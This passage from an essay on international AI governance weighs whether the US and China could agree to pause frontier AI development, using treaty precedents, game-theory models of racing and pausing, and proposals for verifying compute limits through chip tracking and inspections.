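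Companies also have less independence than their spending suggests, as Anthropic found when the June export order took Fable offline. Governments' main weakness is a lack of knowledge, which would make a treaty clumsy and prone to mistakes but wouldn't stop two determined governments from imposing one on their own companies.

### Too many countries

The last argument is that a treaty covering every dangerous developer will need more and more members if, each year, smaller groups can do what only the largest labs could do the year before. Smugglers move chips across borders, researchers change jobs, and anyone can download open weights the day a lab publishes them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) contrasts AI with the Montreal Protocol and lists diffusion, intangibility and the dominance of private companies among the features that make AI harder to govern.

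But this argument is about old capabilities. New ones still appear in very few places, and companies in a handful of countries make the equipment that produces them. Leicht himself relies on this concentration in *Press Play To Continue*, his March 2026 attack on proposals for an AI pause. According to the critical summary in *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, one of his reasons for thinking AI was going well was that liberal democracies control the supply chain. If a few allied countries control the supply of chips, they can also limit who trains frontier models.

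A treaty on frontier training would therefore need few members at first, but it would have to achieve its purpose before the knowledge spread. This is an argument against an agreement meant to last for decades, and it gets stronger each year governments wait.

### Five older agreements

History gives some idea of how much weight these obstacles can bear.

| Agreement | What made it possible | How long it held | How AI differs |
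|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain couldn't afford the race, America didn't need more battleships, and spies could count them | Until the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice | Data centres are as visible as battleships, but their use isn't |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The US had already given up its weapons, and governments doubted their military value | Still in force, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start | Governments expect AI to be extremely useful |
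| START, 1991, and New START, 2010 | The Cold War was ending, and both sides had long practice in counting missiles | START ran its full 15 years; Russia suspended New START in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 | Missiles can be counted, copies of a model can't |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Scientists had found the ozone hole, few firms made the chemicals, and substitutes were in sight | Still in force, with every UN member | A frontier model has no harmless substitute |
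| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Sanctions hurt Iran, and rival powers all wanted to keep it from a bomb | Less than three years before the US left | Nobody can pressure the US or China as they jointly pressured Iran |

Leicht uses the Washington Naval Treaty to argue that good arguments don't stop an arms race until the competitors' interests change. Coe and Vaynman explain that the treaty covered battleships, but not armies or aircraft, because battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, so navies could check compliance without inspectors. British admirals also had a reason to keep inspectors out, since their stocks of war material were dangerously low and they didn't want France to find out. The treaty saved money, but the navies put more effort into cruisers, which it limited only in size. A ceiling on training compute could similarly lead labs to put more effort into better algorithms.

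The biological weapons treaty is the most discouraging precedent for an agreement without inspection. The Soviet Union violated it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow didn't admit the truth until 1992. Governments spent the late 1990s trying to add inspections to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspectors might expose its biodefence work and its drug companies' secrets, which is almost exactly the transparency-security trade-off.

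New START dealt with that trade-off better. Russian and American inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. The treaty broke down anyway because relations collapsed over the war in Ukraine. Governments may abandon an agreement even when good inspection methods have made it possible.

The Montreal Protocol is the strongest counterexample to the claim that global cooperation is impossible, since governments acted before most people had felt any harm. Detecting a violation also didn't depend on the violator's honesty. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that someone was again emitting a banned chemical and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. But the main producers of the banned chemicals expected to sell the replacements, while an AI lab that gives up its next model has nothing similar to sell unless a safer model turns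 out to be just as profitable.

Leicht thinks the Iran deal is the best guide to what AI agreements could look like, because it was narrow, covered one country's programme, and had Chinese and Russian support. Its inspectors could closely monitor reactors and enrichment plants but had no easy access to military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend that gap, arguing that Iran would have refused anything more intrusive. The deal ended because a new American president rejected it while Iran was still largely complying, and better inspection could not have prevented that. But Vaynman's later book, as New Books Network summarises it, argues that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest sometimes makes arms control possible.

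These are famous treaties, and the failed negotiations that nobody remembers would make a much longer list.

### After the autumn of 2026

The new US-China dialogue and incident channel weaken the claim that the two governments can't talk because they disagree too much about AI's importance. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, though he didn't define the word.

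The autumn's events are also slight evidence against the claim that Washington has nothing to gain. Washington wanted warnings that only Beijing could give and no American law could have secured. The same summit covered roughly $60 billion of tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce, so AI is now part of a larger bargain in which each side has other things to trade. That makes concessions on AI easier to obtain, but also easier to withdraw when the two countries quarrel over something else.

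The argument about inspection is as strong as before, because neither government offered to allow inspections. The argument about speed gained some support, because the two sides still hadn't published a definition of an incident by early December. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro also gave some support to the argument about spread.

Leicht predicted that any cooperation would be narrow and transactional, follow alarming events, and be settled by heads of government in person. On this point, the autumn summits fit his prediction better than they fit the hopes of people who want a global AI treaty.

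### How impossible?

People who call global cooperation impossible can mean at least three different things. The literal meaning is that no agreement can ever work. Neither Leicht nor Wilkinson and colleagues say this, and it is false as a general rule, since bitter enemies have accepted inspections of their most dangerous weapons.

A second version holds that governments won't accept serious limits before a crisis. This is close to what Leicht and Wilkinson et al. believe, and it may well be right for verified limits on training. But Leicht counts many things as a trigger, including an arms race becoming too expensive, as it had for Britain in 1922. If any change in what governments want counts, the theory amounts to saying that governments sign agreements when they want to, which no treaty could disprove. It is more useful to test the stricter claim that governments won't accept limits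 until harm is visible. The Montreal Protocol is evidence against that claim, though it was an easier case.

The third version, which fits the evidence best so far, is that cooperation is possible only in narrow matters. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that such limited cooperation is possible. UN Today calls a comprehensive treaty unrealistic but says major powers could agree on risk thresholds, testing standards and incident reports. Catherine Thorbecke, in a September column that ran in Jewish World Review, saw a "narrow opening" with Beijing and thought American labs faced the fiercest pressure from one another, whatever they said about China.

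Narrow agreements can matter a great deal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty covered one class of missile and led the two superpowers to destroy nearly 2,700 of them. A ban on training AI models above a certain size would also be narrow, but it would cover the part of the AI race that both governments most want to win, and they would have to give outsiders enough access to their best models to verify compliance.

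## When would restraint serve each country's own interest?

Two governments can both prefer a joint pause to a race and still end up racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows this with a small example. One country leads in AI and another follows, and each chooses whether to pause its frontier programme or push ahead. The table gives the value of each outcome to the country making the choice.

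| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. If one country pauses, the other gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If one country advances, the other gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Each government does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if both paused.

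Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, derives the four numbers from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control over AI is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both advance, and which goes entirely to a country that advances alone. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value, and its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A joint pause is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while a breakout that the other country never responds to is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

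These inputs are all assumptions, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The example helps show how the parts of an agreement depend on each other, but it can't predict what Washington or Beijing would do.

### Repeating the choice

Suppose the two governments faced the same choice every year, and each threatened to race forever if the other broke out once. A government that keeps pausing gets 2.5 a year. A government that cheats gets 3.2 once and 1.0 every year after that. If δ is the weight it gives next year's payoff relative to this year's, pausing is at least as good when

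2.5 ≥ (1 − δ) × 3.2 + δ × 1.0

This gives δ ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 0.32. Even a fairly impatient government would meet this condition, since it only has to value next year about a third as much as this year.

The threat works only if there is a next year in which to carry it out. If one breakout gives a country a permanent lead, it can ignore the threat. A known end date also undermines the threat. Both governments will race in the last year because neither can be punished afterwards. They then have no reason to hold back in the year before, and so on back to the first year.

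Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, model a contest that could end in any round. The end comes when one country builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people at most mental work. They call the prize for arriving first A and the prize for arriving second B. A country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of arriving first anyway. Haste imposes a cost c on both. The temptation to accelerate against a cautious rival is therefore

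g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If the countries choose only once and g is positive, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they choose repeatedly, and h is the chance that AGI arrives in any given round, caution can hold without any threat of punishment when

g × h / (1 − h) < what a cautious country gains per round over one that accelerates

When AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each round, the temptation counts for only about a nineteenth of its full size. At 50%, it counts in full. Restraint is therefore easiest when AGI seems far away, which is also when governments have the least reason to negotiate about it. If the temptation is positive, the formula also requires that cautious countries earn more than hasty ones before AGI arrives, which is hard to believe in an industry where better models attract more customers. Threats of punishment relax this requirement, but only while AGI is far enough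 away for the punishment to hurt.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. Root starts with a single choice in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that repeated play, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first each make the competition worse.

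A large final prize can also outweigh the ordinary rewards of cooperation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game that lasted nine rounds on average. Players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward and cost them 1, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Each round offered a prize of 4, but winning the race was worth 100. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development.

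### Discovering a breakout in time

A rival that discovers a breakout early can restart its own programme, so that the cheat gets the racing payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. If q is the chance of discovery in time, cheating stops paying when

2.5 ≥ q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2

The answer is again about 0.32, because a country deciding whether to cheat weighs the same possible gain against the same possible loss. With repetition the loss comes next year, and with monitoring it comes this year if the rival notices.

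A surprisingly low chance of discovery, 32%, is enough to make cheating a bad bet. But a government that cheats anyway, perhaps because it misjudges the odds, would still go undetected 68% of the time, so a cautious leader may want much better protection.

The rival must also be willing to restart. In Gan's example it is, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6, but this depends on how dangerous a race is. If a lone breakout still carries a 20% risk but a race between two countries carries more than about 53%, waiting is the better choice under Gan's formulas. The country that kept its promise would then rather let the other win than join a race that would probably destroy both, so its threat to restart would not deter the other from racing. Game theorists call this situation chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

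### When racing looks too dangerous

Fear of catastrophe can also remove a government's reason to break a joint pause. If p is the chance that a lone breakout ends in catastrophe, the breakout is worth 5 × (1 − p) − 0.8. At Gan's 20%, that is 3.2, more than the 2.5 a joint pause is worth. The two are equal at 34%. Above that, a government that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too.

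The prisoner's dilemma has now become a trust game, also called a stag hunt, in which both countries prefer to pause together but neither wants to pause alone. Fear makes an agreement possible, but each side still needs some assurance that the other will pause. Suppose the risk is 40% whether one country advances or both do. Advancing while the rival pauses is then worth 2.2, and pausing while the rival advances is worth 0.4, with the other two payoffs unchanged. With these payoffs, a government should pause only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the other will too.

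Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue more broadly that the race is a problem of trust. Americans who want to race to superintelligence usually assume it would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if this is true, the race is extremely dangerous because it raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI.

How much risk it takes to turn the race into a trust game depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, weighs the loss from catastrophe against the gain from winning. If the two are equally large, the risk must be 50%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. A commenter objected that individual leaders might value winning enormously, because superintelligence might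 save them from dying of old age. Such leaders would accept a much higher risk than the post assumes.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the strength of the two countries vary as well. They give the winner of a race a 15% chance of catastrophe if it raced, and none if it paused to make its system safe. For two equally strong countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give these results:

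| How bad catastrophe is, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| From about 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if each trusts the other; otherwise both race |
| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

If the loser would still enjoy 30% of the winner's benefits, the lower threshold drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. A clear lead can leave only one country willing to pause. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both countries followed the same policy, it would pause alone once catastrophe was about 1.4 times as bad as winning was good, but the follower would keep racing until catastrophe was about 3.6 times as bad. Between those two thresholds, the leader's restraint gives the follower its best chance of winning.

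Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing experts' warnings, polls and the first AI safety summits. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's evidence comes mostly from Western experts and voters, while its model depends on what the two governments believe. The Qiushi essay in November is some evidence that Beijing shares this fear, but Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" suggests that Washington may not.

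Reducing the value of winning the AI race could encourage restraint as much as increasing the danger would. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely disarm or invade a nuclear-armed rival. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons or find other ways to deliver them, and the attacker could never test its plan beforehand. If he is right, winning the race is worth less than many people think. In Gan's example, halving the value of control from 4 to 2 makes a breakout and a joint pause each worth 1.6, so a country no longer gains anything by cheating. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so Fearon's argument will reduce the temptation to cheat only if they accept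 it.

### Why Gan's agreement runs out of time

Most of these models treat a pause as a single decision. Gan asks how the temptation to cheat changes during the pause, partly to test Plan A, a proposed five-year pause between the United States and China.

The model starts with the follower's catch-up time, the months it would need to reach a leader that had stopped. The follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, about 11% in the main example, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If its own research runs at a steady speed,

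catch-up time / initial lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. With u at 3.9, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up. Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked out from them that diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share directly.

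The catch-up time sets the response window, the time the leader has to discover a secret programme and act on it. If restarting takes a month, the window is a month shorter than the catch-up time. In Gan's main example, the leader can restart immediately, so the window equals the catch-up time.

Monitoring has to find a breakout within that window often enough to make cheating unattractive. Let m be the average number of findings per month while a secret programme is running. The chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which must reach 0.32. This sets a lower bound on monitoring:

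m ≥ 0.383 / w

If the window is 12 months, m must be about 0.032, so a finding takes an average of 31 months. Halving the window doubles the monitoring required.

Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher under a joint pause than in a race, but Gan assumes that monitoring lowers it by 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. A monitored pause therefore benefits each country only if m is below 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. This upper bound meets the lower bound when the window is 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter than this critical length, enough monitoring to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

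Gan then assumes that data centres keep growing during the pause, with compute doubling every six months while both countries' models stay frozen. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and so reaches the frozen frontier in less time, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Monitoring needed, in findings per month | Cost to each country (at most 1.5) |
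|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, about halfway through a planned pause of 36 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would do better by racing than by paying the inspectors.

That date may be optimistic even with Gan's inputs. Gan analyses each review date as a separate game, but two governments that expected their agreement to fail at month 19 might start cheating well before then. The monitoring is also only enough to remove the incentive to cheat. A leader who insisted on catching 90% of breakouts would need six times as much monitoring at the start, at a cost of about 5.2 to each country.

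The example also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen model, which Gan points out need not be true. Even if the follower advanced secretly for the entire 36 months, the leader would still finish developing the strongest AI first, at month 39.6, because the follower would have no more of the leader's ideas to learn from and its own research is slow. The short window matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for a cyberattack or coercion.

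### What would lengthen or shorten it

| Change to Gan's example | Last month at which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |
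| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Cooperation never starts |

Equal safety research makes the pause safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the example raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the critical window to 5.44 months. Cheaper monitoring helps more. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would work until month 31.8, and after that the planned restart would come before a cheat could catch up.

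Countries with similar resources have a harder time cooperating. A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes, so it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, although an agreement could at least begin if monitoring cost half as much. If the two countries also have equal models, either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats, so cooperation can start only if a small lead is harmless. If it takes a 12-month lead to decide the contest, cooperation works until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is enough, cooperation never starts.

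An agreement between the United States and China would probably end sooner than the one in Gan's main example. The follower in that example does its own research at 13% of the leader's speed, the speed that about 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. By Epoch AI's count, China has installed roughly a seventh as much AI computing capacity as the United States since 2022. If Chinese labs used theirs equally well, Gan's formula would put their research at about 37% of American speed, and the agreement would end between month 2.5 and month 8. The comparison is crude because labs use many of those chips to serve customers.

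Whether a joint pause holds also depends on the follower's share of the benefits. In Gan's model, when the leader expects to win more in a race, it also gets more from a joint pause and the follower gets less, so the follower is more tempted to break out. *The IAEA Solution* proposes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides keep such a pact because it benefits them, without an outside authority to enforce it. For AI, the leader could share medical or scientific tools but would have to withhold the methods that make a breakout faster.

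### The risks of racing and pausing

Gan also simulates the transition from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes the leader 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project. If a follower also races, the combined risk rises to 80%.

| What the countries do | Risk of catastrophe |
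|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

In Gan's model, a 12-month joint pause is hardly safer than a 12-month pause by the leader alone. A joint pause can go on longer, though, while a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months lets the follower overtake it. The large reductions in danger also depend on the optimistic assumption that a year of safety research at the normal rate makes every later system almost two-thirds less dangerous. If the research were less productive, pausing would achieve less.

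These figures also assume that whoever finishes first ends the danger from the other country's AI. If both countries keep going until they finish, the risk is 99% with racing, 94% with a 12-month pause by the leader, and 79% even with a joint 24-month pause. The last figure is high mainly because the follower does less safety research and eventually finishes its own dangerous system.

A country that slows down alone can increase the combined risk. If the leader slows whenever its monthly risk reaches a fixed ceiling, the combined risk rises from 80% to 97%, because the delay comes late, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up. If the leader instead spreads the delay over the whole period, giving 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout, the risk falls to 41%. The leader can also gain time by protecting its ideas. Halving their diffusion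 lengthens the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it by 1.3 months.

The simulated risks don't match the 10%, 20% and 40% that Gan used to calculate the agreement's end date. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the agreement game, racing is so deadly at first that the leader wouldn't resume it even if the other side broke out, so its threat to do so deters no one. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, but the agreement then works only until month 10.4. Lowering the leader's full-speed risk from 75% to 25% makes the threat believable from the start but reduces what the countries gain by pausing, and cooperation fails almost immediately. If monitoring then cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 5.3. An agreement of this kind needs governments that fear a race enough to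 pay for inspections but would still join one if the other side cheated.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

A country that monitors its rival learns whether the rival is cheating, but it may also learn how strong the rival is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that knowing a rival's strength can increase the danger.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from not at all to as much as it would mind a disaster.

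In one case of the model, two teams have the greatest enmity, and their skills differ by up to twice the advantage a team gains by dropping all precautions. If neither team knows its own skill, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%. If both teams know both skills, the risk is 42%, because teams that discover they are nearly level have a strong incentive to cut corners. Adding rivals also raises the risk in most versions of the model. With five teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, the risk is 60%.

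In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. Public knowledge can then ease competition as well as intensify it, since two states may discover that they are far apart and stop competing so hard. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to decide the winner, and that it is safer when luck matters more.

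They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had four, while it had 40. The example only partly supports their point, because the United States kept building after it discovered the mistake and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. They use the launch of Sputnik in 1957 to illustrate the opposite effect. President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet launch showed that his country was narrowly behind.

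Experts disagree about which effect would be stronger with AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about rivals' progress is the main danger and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result suggests that both could be right at different times. Openness would help while the route to powerful AI is unclear, but could become dangerous once everyone knows what to build and a few weeks could decide who gets there first. An agreement could limit that danger by letting inspectors confirm that a country has paused without revealing how good its best model is.

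The follower's reaction also depends on how hostile the two countries are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if they are only moderately hostile, or if the follower isn't very capable, the follower avoids risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader that fears a reckless follower may therefore have more room for caution than it thinks, provided relations don't get much worse.

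### Conditions for lasting cooperation

The models suggest that two rival countries would keep a pause out of self-interest under these conditions:

- Both governments prefer a joint pause to a race, and each is confident enough that the other will comply. Even in a trust game, suspicion can start a race that neither wants.
- Each can discover a breakout while it still has time to respond, unless both already think that breaking out alone is too dangerous to be worthwhile.
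- If deterrence is necessary, each would really restart after discovering a breakout. A race that looks almost certain to end in catastrophe makes this threat hard to believe.
- Checking costs each country less than it gains from the pause. Gan counts only money and effort, so the military and commercial secrets that inspectors might expose have to be added to the bill.
- The agreement limits the growth of compute, or it provides for faster detection or an earlier restart as the response window shrinks.
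- The weaker country gets enough out of the pause to prefer it to a gamble on winning.
- No one outside the agreement can reach the frontier while the members wait. Gan's model has only two countries, and a lab in a third could end the pause without either of them cheating.

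## What would a verifiable agreement contain, and how would it end?

The most detailed proposals for limiting AI by agreement come from two small American research groups, and both start with a deal between the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out Plan A, under which AI would keep advancing but more slowly. *AI 2040* is written as a story about the years to 2040, but the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

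| | MIRI's draft, November 2025 | Plan A, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe | Delay superintelligence until about 2040 |
| Main limit | Fixed ceilings on training compute | A capability ceiling that both countries raise together, then a pause in the mid-2030s |
| Chips | Monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100s | Mutual audits of all large data centres |
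| Research | A ban on work that advances general AI | Labs publish their methods but keep their weights private |
| Countries outside | Export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, disruption of their AI projects | Membership in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth |
| Who decides | A council that starts with the US and China | Each government regulates its own labs while the other watches |

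MIRI's draft limits training by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is low enough that nobody would be allowed to train even DeepSeek-R1 again, which was released in early 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still build specialised AI such as software for self-driving cars.

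Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its top rated speed, a cluster of that size would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the ceiling.

Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, which is one reason Scher and colleagues set cautious limits on training. They also wanted to halt development before AI could do much of AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI may already have reached that point. Anthropic uses its newest models in research on later ones, so a treaty signed now would probably need limits on use that the 2025 draft leaves out.

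Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Members of their proposed agreement would therefore deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refuse to join, then impose sanctions and visa bans, and finally use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. The draft doesn't rule out force. A treaty normally binds only the states that sign it, so a government that had never agreed to the limits would have good reason to call such action an attack.

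Plan A relies more on rewards. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side can audit. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models there under the shared ceiling. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that is about as capable as the best human experts, and set vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment. They build superintelligence only if that work succeeds.

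Neither group expects its proposal to be adopted soon. MIRI concedes that the political will doesn't exist and suggests starting with transparency measures. The group behind Plan A gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

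### How each side would check

No single method would satisfy two governments that expect each other to cheat, so both proposals combine several.

| Method | What it can show | When it could start | Main expense | What the other side might learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a government admits to having | Now | Paperwork | Where the data centres are |
| Chip counts | Whether declared chips match production and sales | Now, though old chips take longer | Auditors in a few factories, and detective work | Who bought which chips |
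| Inspections | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Now | Permanent staff and cameras | The layout and security of the sites |
| Monitoring of use | Whether chips are training a forbidden model | Crude versions soon, most others after years of work | Billions of dollars of equipment | Possibly weights, methods and customers' data |
| Intelligence | Undeclared sites and purchases | Now | Mostly in existing budgets | Little, unless the accuser reveals its sources |
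| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and what people intend | Now | Rewards and asylum | Anything the person knows |

Although a declaration proves nothing by itself, it makes any large undeclared site a violation, so inspectors who found one wouldn't have to prove that someone had trained a forbidden model there.

Chip counts work because so few companies make AI chips. Auditors at the factories of TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC could record every new chip and follow it to its data centre. Old chips are harder to account for. Plan A proposes tracing them through manufacturers' sales records, and estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of them. Kokotajlo also estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress sits in large data centres owned by big companies, which makes the search easier.

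The 98.5% figure is a forecast by people who want the plan to work, and no government has tried such a search. The mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese trade data on AI servers shows how far official records can disagree. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because developers are learning to spread one training run over several smaller sites.

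A chip could also report its location by answering coded messages from servers at known places. The delay would show the chip's maximum distance from each server. A reply that arrives one millisecond after the message was sent must come from within about 150 kilometres, since no signal travels faster than light. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place, so the method needs chips that resist tampering better than today's.

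Inspections require no new technology. Inspectors would visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. Governments could therefore have a verifiable agreement quickly if they wanted one badly enough to let many foreign inspectors into their most valuable facilities.

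### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. Chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights, while a chip that answers a customer's question only has to take in some text and send some out. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, which would hinder training more than answering questions. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links with one another but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. Over a link of 10 megabytes a second, a full update to a model with a trillion weights would take more than a day to send, even at one byte per weight.

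Inspectors could enforce such a limit without seeing any of the lab's code, and engineers could install it with small changes to existing equipment. It would be less reliable against training methods that need less communication, and would interfere with legitimate services that handle video.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a closer check that engineers could add to existing data centres. Devices on the cables record what goes in and out. The operator declares what each job was, and inspectors rerun some of the jobs on separate machines to see whether the results match. They need to rerun only a small share. If inspectors picked one job in a million at random, an operator who had faked a million jobs would have a 63% chance of being caught, and one who had faked three million would have a 95% chance.

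If rerunning a job gives matching results, that shows the operator ran the declared program, but someone still has to judge whether the program breaks the rules. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the amount of compute used for training, reveal too little to stop a determined cheat, though negotiators might prefer to check only those. But letting inspectors see more could also let them steal more. A slow connection on the machine that reruns the jobs would keep it from leaking a model's weights, because the file is enormous, but it might not stop the leak of a valuable training method, which might fit in a few pages.

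A third design puts a guarded processor beside each AI chip. The processor checks the chip's work and reports only whether it follows the rules. It sits inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that designers could build and test one version in under two years. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that Plan A's monitoring system was one to two years away.

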